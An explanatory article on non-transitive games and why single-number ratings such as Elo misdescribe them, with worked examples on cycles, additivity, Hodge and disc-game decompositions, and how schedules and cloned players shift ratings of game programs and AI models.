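# Non-transitive games and the limits of single-number ratings

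## Games, cycles and what an Elo rating assumes

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest non-transitive game. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, forming a cycle in which none of the three is best. In chess, by contrast, if player A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will generally beat C too. Chess federations can therefore give each player one number, the Elo rating, and use it to predict results. AI researchers now rank game-playing programs and chatbots the same way. But many games fall somewhere between chess and rock-paper-scissors, and one number per player misdescribes them to the extent that they contain cycles.

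Rock, paper and scissors cannot be scored so that the higher score always wins. Paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, so paper would need a higher score than rock, and rock a higher score than scissors. That would put paper above scissors, but scissors beats paper, so scissors would also have to be above paper.

### Strategies, payoff tables and cycles

A strategy is a complete way of playing a game, with a response to every situation that can come up, such as "always play rock". A trained program that has stopped learning and a person with fixed habits also count as strategies, so "strategy" and "player" are often interchangeable in this subject.

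A payoff table gives, for every pair of strategies, how often (or by how much) one beats the other. For rock-paper-scissors, with a draw as half a win, it looks like this:

| | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) uses tables in which the entry for A against B and the entry for B against A sum to one. A beats B when A's entry is above 0.5, so a player who wins 51% of the games beats the opponent. Winning a single game does not necessarily mean that a player beats the opponent in this sense.

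A game is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. An example is a game in which each player holds one numbered card and the higher card wins. A cycle is a closed chain of strategies in which each beats the next and the last beats the first, as in rock, scissors, paper and back to rock. One cycle is enough to make a game non-transitive, however orderly the rest of it is. Bertrand and colleagues picture a spectrum, with games that have no cycle at one end and games in which a single cycle takes in every player at the other, and they place real games in between. (The spinning-top hypothesis is a proposal about which levels of skill the cycles collect at.)

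Cycles can involve more than three players, but if no pair is exactly even, checking for cycles of three is enough to tell whether any cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way until three players remain. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, a 2025 paper on ranking what people and animals prefer, relies on this argument to justify counting only circular triples.

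In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move at random a third of the time. Whatever the opponent does, they then win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third on average. In a transitive game, the equilibrium is to always play the top strategy.

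Cycles can appear in games whose rules weren't designed to produce them. In *Optimal Play, Nontransitivity, and Nash Equilibria in Dice Bingo*, Hemmer and Ong (2026) studied a game from a children's maths club. Each player fills a three-by-three board with numbers from 2 to 12, both players watch the same rolls of two dice and mark matching squares, and the first to complete a line of three wins. The average number of rolls a board needs doesn't reliably predict which board will win. One board, filled with sixes, sevens and nines, needs 12.77 rolls on average, while another, with only sixes and sevens, needs 11.37, but the slower board wins 53% of the races between them. A six or a seven helps both boards, while a nine helps only the slower one. Hemmer and Ong also found sets of three boards that beat one another in a cycle. They computed the winning chances exactly, so lucky rolls can't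 explain the result.

### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo was a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master. He devised his system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960, and the world federation, FIDE, followed in 1970. Many sports rankings hand out points as rewards, so many for winning this tournament and so many for that one. Elo wanted a statistical estimate instead, a number from which one could work out the likely result of a game. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the formula is

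$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises that to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76%, and a lead of 400 to about 91%, or odds of ten to one. Where draws are possible, they count as half a win, so the formula predicts an average score rather than a chance of winning. The predictions depend only on the difference between the ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change them. Whoever runs a rating list therefore has to fix the scale by convention. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between artifacts built by AI models, sets the average rating at 1000.

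After each game the ratings move:

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S - E)$$

Here $S$ is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), $E$ is the result the formula predicted, and $K$ sets the size of the step. FIDE uses a $K$ of 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. With $K$ at 20, a player rated 1600 gains about 7 points for beating a player rated 1500 and drops about 13 for losing to them. If both players have the same $K$, the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

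Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, show that the rating gap between two players drifts towards the one value that predicts the true winning chance. If the gap is too wide, the favourite wins less often than the formula predicts and loses points on average. If the gap is too narrow, the reverse happens. Once the gap is near the right value, it fluctuates around it, because every game moves the ratings a little.

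Underneath the formula lies an older piece of statistics, the Bradley-Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo discussed it in the 1920s and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it again in 1952, a history that *On rankings in multiplayer games* (2026) mentions in passing. Each player has a positive strength $\pi$, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

In the Elo model, a game works like a raffle in which each player's number of tickets equals their strength and a single draw decides the winner. A player with three tickets beats a player with one 75% of the time. Multiplying the natural logarithm of each strength by 400/ln 10 (about 174) gives ratings that fit the Elo formula exactly. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many other rating systems are built on the same model, so they share Elo's assumptions.

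Two common ways to compute ratings from results are to update them after each game, as Elo does, or to find the strengths that make all the results together most probable. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks AI models on questions about scientific literature, uses the second method because the running update is sensitive to the order of the games. Two players who start on 1500 and win one game each should end level, but with $K$ at 20 whoever won first ends on 1499.4 and the other on 1500.6. For people, some sensitivity to order is useful because recent games are better evidence of present form. For AI models that don't change between comparisons, it only adds noise. Leaderboards that fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once often still label the ratings "Elo".

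### More than transitivity

Any system that gives each player one number and favours the player with the higher number assumes transitivity. The Elo formula assumes a good deal more, which is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Log-odds of zero mean an even match, 1.0 means a 73% chance of winning, and −1.0 means a 27% chance.

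In the Bradley-Terry model the odds of A against B are $\pi_A/\pi_B$, and the odds of B against C are $\pi_B/\pi_C$. Multiply the two and $\pi_B$ cancels, which leaves $\pi_A/\pi_C$, the odds of A against C. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, states this as a direct consequence of the model. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, it follows that

$$\text{log-odds}(A, C) = \text{log-odds}(A, B) + \text{log-odds}(B, C)$$

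A game is additive if it obeys this rule for any three players. Elo points are log-odds in a different unit, where a log-odds of 1.0 equals about 174 points, so adding rating differences is the same as adding log-odds.

Additivity is stricter than transitivity, so many transitive games are not additive. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Transitivity requires only that A beat C more often than not, so 51% is enough. Additivity requires log-odds of exactly 2.0, which is a win rate of 88% or a gap of 347 rating points. Bertrand and colleagues illustrate the difference with a family of three-player tables. In one of them, player 1 wins 55% of the time against both of the others, while player 2 wins 95% of the time against player 3. There is no cycle, and the players rank in the order 1, 2, 3. But given player 1's win rate against player 2 and player 2's against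 player 3, the Elo rule predicts that player 1 beats player 3 about 96% of the time instead of 55%. No three ratings reproduce the table, and fitted ratings can even put the wrong player first.

Something like this happens with real programs. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper about a chess model that follows instructions on style, rated a number of chess programs in two ways. The first used only their scores against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, limited to a nominal rating of 2000. The second was a Bradley-Terry fit to all 64,746 games. A program called Matilda was rated 3009 by the first method and 2674 by the second. If log-odds added up, the choice of opponent would make no difference beyond chance. A rating of 3009 corresponds to a score of about 99.7%, or three points dropped in a thousand games, and a gap that wide is hard to measure from so few losses. But a shift of the whole scale can't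 explain the difference, because some programs rose under the second method while others fell. This is evidence against additivity in that pool of programs, but not evidence of a cycle.

For a case where transitivity fails as well, three invented players are enough:

| Pairing | Log-odds | Chance of winning | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.0 | 73% | about 174 |
| B against C | 1.0 | 73% | about 174 |
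| C against A | 0.4 | 60% | about 69 |

The first two rows would put A well ahead of C, and in the third row C beats A.

### When a circle in the results is not a cycle in the game

The percentages in that table are true winning chances, so the circle remains however many games A, B and C play, as it does for the bingo boards. In a record of actual results, circles also appear for reasons unrelated to the game.

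Luck alone can produce a cycle. If three equal players meet once each, there are eight possible sets of results. Six give a ranking and two give a cycle, so a quarter of such trios look non-transitive by chance. The same can happen with unequal players. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) includes the case where the players have a strict order and the better one wins any game with the same probability *p*. A trio then shows a cycle with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 20% when the better player wins 73% of the time and still 9% at 90%. If twenty such players meet once each at 90%, about a hundred of the 1,140 possible trios will show a cycle, even though the underlying order is strict.

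Edwards describes a case from Paris in 1821, when three of the best players of France and England, la Bourdonnais, Deschapelles and Cochrane, played chess for a pool of stakes. They met in pairs until one of them had beaten both of the others, and if each won one game they started again. La Bourdonnais won 14 rounds, Deschapelles (who gave the others a handicap) 6, and Cochrane 1. The individual games are not on record. Edwards fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the totals, which puts all three men on one scale with la Bourdonnais clearly on top. Even with this ranking, the fitted probabilities imply that about 15% of the pools ended in a circle, with each player winning one game, which amounts to three or four replays over the 21 rounds.

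Playing more games per pair reduces the effect of luck, but many may be needed. After 100 games, the standard error of a score near 60% is about five percentage points, so C's edge over A in the invented table would only just stand out from an even match. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a cycle produced by luck is equally likely to run in either direction, so one that keeps recurring in the same direction is a sign of real non-transitivity.

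Playing more games doesn't help if the players change along the way. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game around an average that moves slowly. A figure such as "73%" already accounts for the game-to-game variation, but movement in the average can make a cycle appear where there is none. If Alice beats Bob in January, Bob beats Carol in April, and Carol beats Alice in August after Alice has stopped practising, the year's results form a cycle, even though there may have been a clean ranking in every month. Under the definition above, Alice in January and Alice in August are two strategies and belong in separate rows of the payoff table.

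Dominance relations among hens can shift. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies*, a 2016 paper on pecking orders, draws on two-day observations of 14 groups of hens as they settled who dominated whom. Of 56 trios, 15 formed a cycle at some point. Fourteen of these later became rankings, and the other had formed shortly before the observations ended. Cycles lasted 5.2 interactions on average, compared with 54.3 for rankings. Someone who observed the hens only once could easily have reported a cycle that was gone within the hour. Computer programs are easier to study because a saved copy does not learn or tire, and researchers can replay the same pairing until luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the results.

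## Separating general skill from cycles in a table of results

A payoff table with real cycles usually reflects general skill as well, because some players do better than others against nearly everyone. Measuring how much each contributes requires splitting the table into a skill part and a cyclic part. There are several mathematical methods for doing this, and they can give different results even for three players.

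The invented players A, B and C from the previous section are few enough to work through by hand. Each entry below is the row player's log-odds against the column player:

| | against A | against B | against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.2 |

For every pair A and B, the entry for B against A is minus the entry for A against B. This makes the table antisymmetric, and all the methods below rely on this property.

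### The Hodge decomposition

The row averages can serve as ratings: 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. They predict log-odds of 0.2 for A against B, 0.2 for B against C and 0.4 for A against C. Subtracting these predictions from the table leaves 0.8 for A against B, 0.8 for B against C and 0.8 for C against A. The remainders describe a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player is favored over the next by the same amount and nobody has an advantage on average.

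Each part's share of the table is its sum of squared log-odds, counting each pair once, divided by the sum for the whole table. The whole table's sum is 1 + 1 + 0.16 = 2.16. The rating differences contribute 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.24, and the remainder contributes 3 × 0.64 = 1.92. These add up to the total because the two parts are orthogonal (the equivalent of perpendicular for tables), so their squares add as in Pythagoras's theorem. The transitive part is therefore 0.24/2.16, or 11% of the table, and the cyclic part is 89%.

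This is the Hodge decomposition, named after a theorem in geometry. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) applied it to ranking things such as films and web pages, where most pairs have never been compared directly. Their ratings minimize the sum of the squared remainders, and in a full table these ratings are the row averages. They argue that a ranking should come with a "certificate of reliability", and that the size of the remainder provides one. A large remainder means that no single ranking describes the data well.

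The remainder can also show where a ranking fails. Jiang and colleagues give the example of gourmets who may have no consistent preference among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or among caviar, foie gras and truffles, though nearly all of them prefer any of the delicacies to any of the fast food. The ranking is then reliable between the two groups but not within them. Jiang and colleagues also distinguish local cycles, which run through three items, from global cycles, which appear only in longer loops. Global cycles can occur only when some pairs have not been compared, because in a full table any longer cycle breaks down into cycles of three.

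In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) applied the decomposition to log-odds between game-playing programs. They describe Elo as essentially a uniform average of log-odds, and they define additivity as the requirement that the log-odds around every trio sum to zero. For A, B and C, the sum is 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 2.4, so the remainder for each pair is a third of that, or 0.8.

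*The Network HHD* (Strang, Abbott and Thomas, 2020) explains the same condition through betting. It calls a tournament "arbitrage free" if nobody can expect to profit by betting on a circular sequence of results. This requires each circle to be as likely as its reverse. If A, B and C each play one another once, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 32%, while the chance of the reverse circle is 2.9%. A gambler who knew the table could therefore expect to profit.

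Transitive games that aren't additive also fail this test, because the Hodge decomposition assigns part of their results to cycles. In the example of Bertrand and colleagues from the previous section, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. The row averages are 0.13, 0.91 and −1.05, which wrongly puts player 2 first. The remainder is a cycle of 0.98 that makes up 33% of the table, even though the game is transitive.

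Larger groups show the same effect. Suppose the players have a strict order and the better one always wins 73% of the time, however far apart the two are ranked. With *n* players, the transitive part is 2(*n* + 1)/(3*n*) of the table, which is 89% for three players, 70% for twenty and 67% for a hundred, even though there are no cycles at any size. Strang and colleagues call a table "perfectly transitive" only when rating differences reproduce its log-odds exactly. The cyclic part measures the distance from that standard, so it can come from cycles or from margins that don't add up in a strictly ordered game.

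### Disc games and the normal decomposition

The other main approach gives each player two numbers, *u* and *v*, and treats them as a point on a plane. The log-odds of player *i* against player *j* are

$$\text{log-odds}(i, j) = u_i v_j - v_i u_j$$

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call this a disc game in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Each player's point can be drawn as the tip of an arrow from the origin. The formula gives a positive number, meaning that *i* beats *j*, if turning anticlockwise from *i*'s arrow reaches *j*'s arrow in less than half a turn. The log-odds are larger when the arrows are longer or the angle between them is closer to a right angle.

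Bertrand and colleagues proved that a disc game is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, with nothing in between. The test is whether the origin lies inside the players' convex hull, the shape that a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. If the origin is outside, all the arrows fit within half a turn. The player at the clockwise end beats everyone, the next beats everyone but the first, and so on down a ranking. If the origin is inside, no gap between neighbouring arrows is as wide as half a turn. Each player then beats the next one round, and the last beats the first, so a single cycle passes through them all. (The theorem sets aside the borderline case in which the origin lies exactly on the edge.)

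Every antisymmetric table is a sum of discs, though few games are a single disc. The normal decomposition, or Schur decomposition, gives the discs in order of size, with at most *n*/2 of them, rounded down, for *n* players. Its lists of coordinates must be orthogonal, which means that multiplying two lists together player by player gives products that sum to zero. Bertrand and colleagues use this to show that at most one of the discs can be transitive, because the coordinates of a transitive disc can always be chosen so that every *v* is positive, and two lists of positive numbers can't be orthogonal. They call the whole game transitive or cyclic according to its largest disc, and they applied this test to chess and StarCraft II.

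Three players allow only one disc. If A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, −0.4), the formula gives log-odds of 1.0 for A against B, 1.0 for B against C and 0.4 for C against A. Rotating all three points about the origin leaves these log-odds unchanged, so other coordinates would also work. The table counts as fully cyclic here because the origin lies inside the triangle, although it was 11% transitive under the Hodge decomposition.

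The two methods give different results because they define skill differently. The transitive part of the Hodge decomposition is itself a disc, in which *u* is the player's rating and *v* is 1 for everyone, so the formula reduces to a difference in ratings. The Hodge method first removes the best disc of this form. The normal decomposition lets *v* vary from player to player and gives no priority to ratings. For A, B and C, it merges the small ranking and the large circle into one slightly lopsided cycle. For the 55%, 55% and 95% table, it also gives a single disc, but with the origin outside, so it finds no cyclic part, which is a more sensible result than the Hodge method's 33%.

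The label of the largest disc is less helpful for games that mix skill and cycling, because it indicates little about the balance between them. Bertrand and colleagues generated artificial tables by blending the log-odds of an Elo game with those of a cyclic disc game, hid a fifth of the entries and tried to predict them. One disc was nearly perfect when the table came from only one of the games. For an equal blend, its mean squared error was 0.034, hardly better than the 0.036 of plain Elo ratings, while two discs reduced the error to 0.0025.

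The number of discs also doesn't measure how many cycles there are. Twenty players evenly spaced around the origin of a single disc form a cycle through all twenty. If each player instead beats only the next, loses only to the one before, and is even with the rest, the table needs nine discs, by a result in Balduzzi and colleagues' 2019 paper.

### The players in the table

Row averages depend on who is in the table. If a copy of B joins A, B and C, the ratings of A and C move to 0.4 and −0.4, and the transitive part rises from 11% to 31%. With ten players who all play exactly like B, it reaches 76%. The game has not changed, and C still beats A 60% of the time, but most of the table now consists of A beating copies of B and copies of B beating C, which ratings describe well.

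Clones don't affect the disc result here, because a clone sits on the same point as the original and leaves the convex hull unchanged. In a game with several discs, though, clones can change the discs' relative sizes and therefore which one is largest. Removing players affects both methods. Without C, only two players remain, and they can't form a cycle. More generally, Balduzzi and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed.

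The ratings also depend on which pairs play. If A and C never meet, ratings of 1, 0 and −1 fit the remaining results exactly, so the cyclic part is zero and A leads C by 347 Elo points. If A and B never meet instead, a different set of ratings fits exactly and puts A 69 points below C. Hamilton and colleagues proved that any game that isn't additive has at least two schedules of play that lead to different long-run Elo ratings. Their proof uses schedules like these, where the pairings form no closed loop and so no contradiction can appear.

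Strang and colleagues studied randomly drawn players whose traits determine their chances of winning. On average, the cyclic part is larger when more pairs can compete. It is also larger when a player's result against one opponent is a worse guide to the result against another, as measured by the correlation between A's performance against B and A's performance against C. In an additive game that correlation is one half, because A's own rating supplies half of the variation in each result. Among players who choose rock, paper or scissors at random it is zero, because A's result against B gives no information about A's result against C.

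Errors in the table mostly end up in the cyclic part. Twenty players form 190 pairs, but their ratings have only 19 degrees of freedom, because only the differences between ratings matter. The other 171 degrees of freedom belong to the cyclic part. If the errors are independent and equally large for every pair, about 90% of their squared size falls in the cyclic part, rising to 98% with a hundred players. An estimate of the cyclic part from few games per pair is therefore likely to be too high. Strang and colleagues warn that filling in missing results at random also makes a tournament look more cyclic than it is.

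### Log-odds or probabilities

Both decompositions work on any antisymmetric table, including ones that don't use log-odds. For example, we can subtract one half from each winning chance, so that 73% becomes 0.23 and 27% becomes −0.23. For A, B and C this makes little difference, giving a transitive part of 10% instead of 11%. The choice matters more when some results are lopsided. Suppose the better player wins 88% of the time between neighbours and 98% between first and last, as Elo ratings predict for equal gaps of 347 points. The cyclic part is then zero in log-odds but 5% in probabilities, because winning chances flatten out as they approach 100%, which makes the gap between first and last smaller than the sum of the two gaps between neighbours.

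Bertrand and colleagues saw the same thing in their artificial Elo game. A single disc fitted to log-odds predicted the hidden results almost perfectly, while one fitted to probabilities was typically off by about five percentage points.

Log-odds have a drawback of their own, which is that a player who never loses has infinite log-odds. In their 2018 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues give a table for three Go programs: one version of DeepMind's AlphaGo that used its value network, another that used its policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version 70% of the time, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. This is a real cycle, but a row that contains infinity has no usable average. If one treats the perfect score as 99%, the cyclic part in log-odds is 52%. If one treats it as 99.9%, the cyclic part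 is 46%. In probabilities no adjustment is necessary, and the cyclic part is 71%. (Bertrand and colleagues avoid the infinities by fitting predicted winning chances to the results instead of transforming the table first.)

Log-odds are the better scale for measuring how far a game departs from Elo's assumptions, but probabilities are better for measuring the effect on points won and lost, because a difference between 99% and 99.9% barely affects the score.

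### Infinite families of agents

A table can list only a limited number of players, while a neural network has endless possible settings of its weights, each of which is a different strategy. The 2019 paper by Balduzzi and colleagues extends the Hodge decomposition to these infinite families of strategies. The paper focuses on self-play, a form of training in which a program repeatedly learns to beat its latest version. Self-play assumes that a program that beats its latest version also beats the earlier ones, which fails when strategies form cycles.

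In place of a table they use a function $\phi(v, w)$ that gives the advantage of agent *v* over agent *w*, with $\phi(w, v) = -\phi(v, w)$. They call this a functional-form game. An agent's rating is its average advantage over all possible opponents, so an integral replaces the row average:

$$\phi(v, w) = \big(f(v) - f(w)\big) + c(v, w), \qquad f(v) = \int \phi(v, w)\, dw$$

The bracketed term is the transitive part. The remainder $c$ is the cyclic part, which averages to zero over each agent's opponents. Every functional-form game splits this way, as every finite table does.

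The integral needs a probability distribution over the agents, which sets how much each opponent counts. In a finite table every row counts once, so whoever picks the players has already chosen the weights. For an infinite family someone has to choose them explicitly. In the disc game, this choice greatly changes the split between transitive and cyclic parts. If the agents are spread evenly over a whole disc around the origin, every agent's advantages and disadvantages cancel, so all the ratings are zero and the game is 100% cyclic. If they are spread evenly over only the upper half, with the same formula for who beats whom, the transitive part is 72%. The upper half has no cycles, because the agents' directions from the origin all fit within half a turn.

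For neural networks, counting all possible parameter settings equally would give most of the influence to networks that play more or less at random. Giving more weight to the agents that training tends to produce would be closer to what most researchers want to know, but the result would then depend on the training method as well as the game.

### Ordinal potentials

Whether a table contains a cycle depends only on who beats whom, not on the margins. The methods so far also fit the margins, which can cause errors. In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, Vadori and Savani (2023) show that even the transitive disc of a transitive game can put players in the wrong order. They also construct a transitive game whose normal decomposition consists of only two cyclic discs. They say such cases are rare, but a cyclic disc still doesn't prove that a game has a cycle.

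Vadori and Savani compress the margins before computing ratings, so that a narrow win counts nearly as much as a large one. In the 55%, 55% and 95% table, player 1 then has two wins, player 2 has one and player 3 has none, and the ratings come out in the right order. They prove that this works for every transitive game with no even matches, provided the compression is strong enough. The resulting scores are an ordinal potential, which means that the winner of each pairing has the higher score but the size of the gap has no meaning.

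Players in the same cycle have to share a score, because any difference would contradict one of the results. For 20 versions of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, the method put seven versions on levels of their own, then a cycle of twelve on one shared level, and at the bottom one version that lost to all the others.

Vadori and Savani trained a neural network to find the potential, a set of cyclic discs to represent the rest, and the functions that restore the original margins. Across nine games, with three discs each, the network reproduced who beats whom in 95% to 99% of pairings, compared with 92% to 99% for the normal decomposition and 71% to 93% for Elo ratings. Its gain over the normal decomposition was at most four percentage points in any game, and it is slower to compute.

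A more serious limitation is that a single upset can make a very orderly game count as fully cyclic. In most of the nine games, one cycle ran through all the sampled players, so the potential could not rank any of them above another and was switched off. The same would happen with a hundred players in a strict order, except that the last beats the first. One cycle would run from the first player down to the last and back to the first, so all hundred would have the same potential, even though only one of the 4,950 pairings breaks the order.

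### What "how cyclic is this game?" can mean

Two older measures also ignore the margins. Kendall's counts the trios that form a cycle, and Slater's counts the results one would have to reverse to get a clean ranking. Strang and colleagues favour the Hodge measure over both, partly because it can cope with missing pairs and partly because Slater's is impractical to compute for large groups. It also changes smoothly, whereas a shift from 51% to 49% in one pairing can create or destroy a cycle. The measures look like this for three of the examples above, with the hundred players winning 73% of the time in every pairing, including the upset:

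| | A, B and C | The 55%, 55%, 95% table | A hundred players, one upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trios that form a cycle | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 98 of 161,700 |
| Results to reverse | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclic part (Hodge, log-odds) | 89% | 33% | 33% |
| Levels in the ordinal potential | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The middle column has no cycle and the right-hand one has a cycle through every player, yet their cyclic parts are equal to the nearest percentage point. Without the upset, the figure for the hundred players would still be 33%. The cyclic part shows how badly one number per player will predict results, but it is a poor guide to how many cycles there are. Finding out whether a best player exists requires looking at who beats whom.

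A percentage also depends on the group of players, the pairings and the scale. "Chess is 10% cyclic" has no definite meaning until someone specifies all three, and a comparison between two games is fair only if all three are the same for both. Even then, a game can look more transitive just because its sample has more near-identical players.

The existence of a cycle is a more robust finding than any percentage. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, that remains true on either scale, whichever other players are added to the table. The absence of a cycle is a weaker finding because it covers only the players tested, and adding one more player could create a cycle.

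## Where Elo-style ratings go wrong

One can fit Elo ratings to any game, additive or not, and the list of numbers looks the same either way. When the game isn't additive, the ratings are a compromise that can predict the wrong winner or put players in the wrong order, and they can change when the schedule or the entrants change. The worked examples below assume enough games that luck doesn't matter, so any error comes from the one-number model.

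### A cycle in a full round robin

In a full round robin every pair plays equally often. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in their 2018 paper that the ratings then settle where each player's predicted total score equals the actual total. The invented players A, B and C average 1.13, 1.00 and 0.87 points from their two pairings. To match those totals, A has to sit 31 points above B, and B 31 points above C:

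| Pairing | Rating gap | Predicted chance | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 31 | 54% | 73% |
| B against C | 31 | 54% | 73% |
| A against C | 62 | 59% | 40% |

A's two predictions add up to 113%, and so do A's two true chances, so the totals are right. But every prediction is off by 19 percentage points, and the last one has the wrong player as the favorite. More games would not help, because the ratings already match the totals, which are all they can match.

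A common way to score such forecasts is log loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and giving each player a 50% chance in every game scores 0.693. The Elo predictions for A, B and C score 0.685, while the true chances would score 0.613. The ratings therefore achieve about a tenth of the possible improvement over coin-toss forecasts. In rock-paper-scissors they achieve no improvement, because all three moves get the same rating.

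Balduzzi and colleagues found the same error in the cycle of Zen and two versions of AlphaGo. Ratings fitted to eight Go programs made the policy version a 59% favourite against the value version and the value version a 58% favourite against Zen, but in both pairings the other program won more often.

### The wrong order without a cycle

Ratings can also misplace players who have a perfectly clear order. In one table from the family that Bertrand and colleagues studied, player 1 beats both of the others 60% of the time and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time:

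| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | Total | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | – | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1552 |
| Player 2 | 0.40 | – | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1591 |
| Player 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | – | 0.45 | 1356 |

Player 1 wins more than half its games against every opponent, but player 2 has a higher total score because it beats player 3 so often. Elo therefore ranks player 2 first, 39 rating points ahead of player 1. Those ratings imply that player 1 wins 44% of the games between the two, but it actually wins 60%.

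Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove the general rule behind this. When every pair is equally likely to meet, Elo ranks players by average win rate. If player 1 in Bertrand and colleagues' tables wins a share *g* of the games against each opponent, and player 2 wins a share *d* against player 3, their win rates add up to 2*g* and 1 − *g* + *d*. Elo therefore puts player 2 first whenever *d* is greater than 3*g* − 1. With *g* at 55%, player 2 needs to beat player 3 only slightly more than 65% of the time, but once *g* reaches two thirds, the error can't happen.

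Tang and colleagues also use a stricter condition than transitivity, called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires the higher-ranked player of any pair to do at least as well as the lower-ranked one against every other opponent. Player 1 fails this condition by beating player 3 only 60% of the time, while player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. When the condition holds, ranking players by average win rate recovers the true order, and so does Elo in a full round robin.

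Whether player 2's rating is a mistake depends on what the rating is for. Player 2 is the most likely of the three to finish top of a long league among them. But Elo's formula is meant to predict individual matches, and player 1 is more likely to win a match against player 2.

### Ratings that depend on the schedule

So far every pair has played equally often. Hamilton and colleagues asked what happens under other schedules, where a schedule is the probability $Q_{ij}$ that players *i* and *j* are the next to meet. They call a set of ratings final if the next game is not expected to change any of them. In log-odds units, with $P_{ij}$ for the true chance that *i* beats *j* and $\sigma$ for the function that turns log-odds back into a chance, this means that for every player *i*

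$$\sum_j Q_{ij}\,P_{ij} = \sum_j Q_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Each player's average score must equal the average score that the final ratings predict, with each opponent weighted by how often the schedule pairs them with that player. We can use this equation to prove the previous section's theorem that the final ratings of a non-additive game depend on the schedule.

The loop-free schedules in the proof are spanning trees, so they connect all the players. To find the final ratings, we can set one player's rating to zero and work outwards, choosing each new player's rating so that the gap to the neighbour already rated equals their true log-odds. Every pairing on the schedule then gets exactly the right prediction, which satisfies the equation. The rating gap between any two players is the sum of the log-odds along the one path between them.

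If the table isn't additive, some two players have two paths between them with different sums. From A to C, the direct path gives −0.4 and the path through B gives 2.0. One can build a spanning tree around each path, and the two trees give A and C different final gaps, which proves the theorem. With only three players, dropping one pairing is enough to make a tree:

| Schedule | A | B | C | Order |
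|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairings, equally often | 1531 | 1500 | 1469 | A, B, C |
| A and C never meet | 1674 | 1500 | 1326 | A, B, C |
| A and B never meet | 1396 | 1639 | 1465 | B, C, A |
| B and C never meet | 1535 | 1361 | 1604 | C, A, B |

The players and their winning chances are the same in every row, but any of the three can be rated highest, depending on the schedule. Ratings fitted to an incomplete schedule perfectly predict the pairings it includes and badly misjudge the one it leaves out. Without games between A and B, for instance, the ratings give A a 20% chance against B instead of 73%.

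A schedule can have this effect even if it includes every pairing. Suppose A and C meet more often than the other two pairs do. If they meet about 2.3 times as often, all three players have equal ratings. If they meet ten times as often, C leads A by about 50 points, whereas C trailed A by 62 in the full round robin. Hamilton and colleagues call the set of final ratings that a game can produce its "Elotope", which is a single point if the game is additive.

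Tang and colleagues warn that an uneven schedule can make Elo rank players in the wrong order even under strong stochastic transitivity. For example, four players could have a strict order in which the better player wins 73% of the time in every pairing. The best plays only the worst, the worst also plays the third, and the third also plays the second. A 73% win rate puts a player 174 points above the opponent, so if the worst player is at 0, the best and the third are both at 174 and the second is at 347. The second-best player is therefore rated above the best, whose only games are against the worst. A full round robin would rank all four correctly.

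### Copies of a player

Adding a clone has much the same effect as changing the schedule. If a copy of C joins the full round robin of A, B and C, B moves 35 points ahead of A, because B beats both copies of C 73% of the time and A loses to both. This happens even though A still beats B 73% of the time. With three extra copies of C, A drops to last place.

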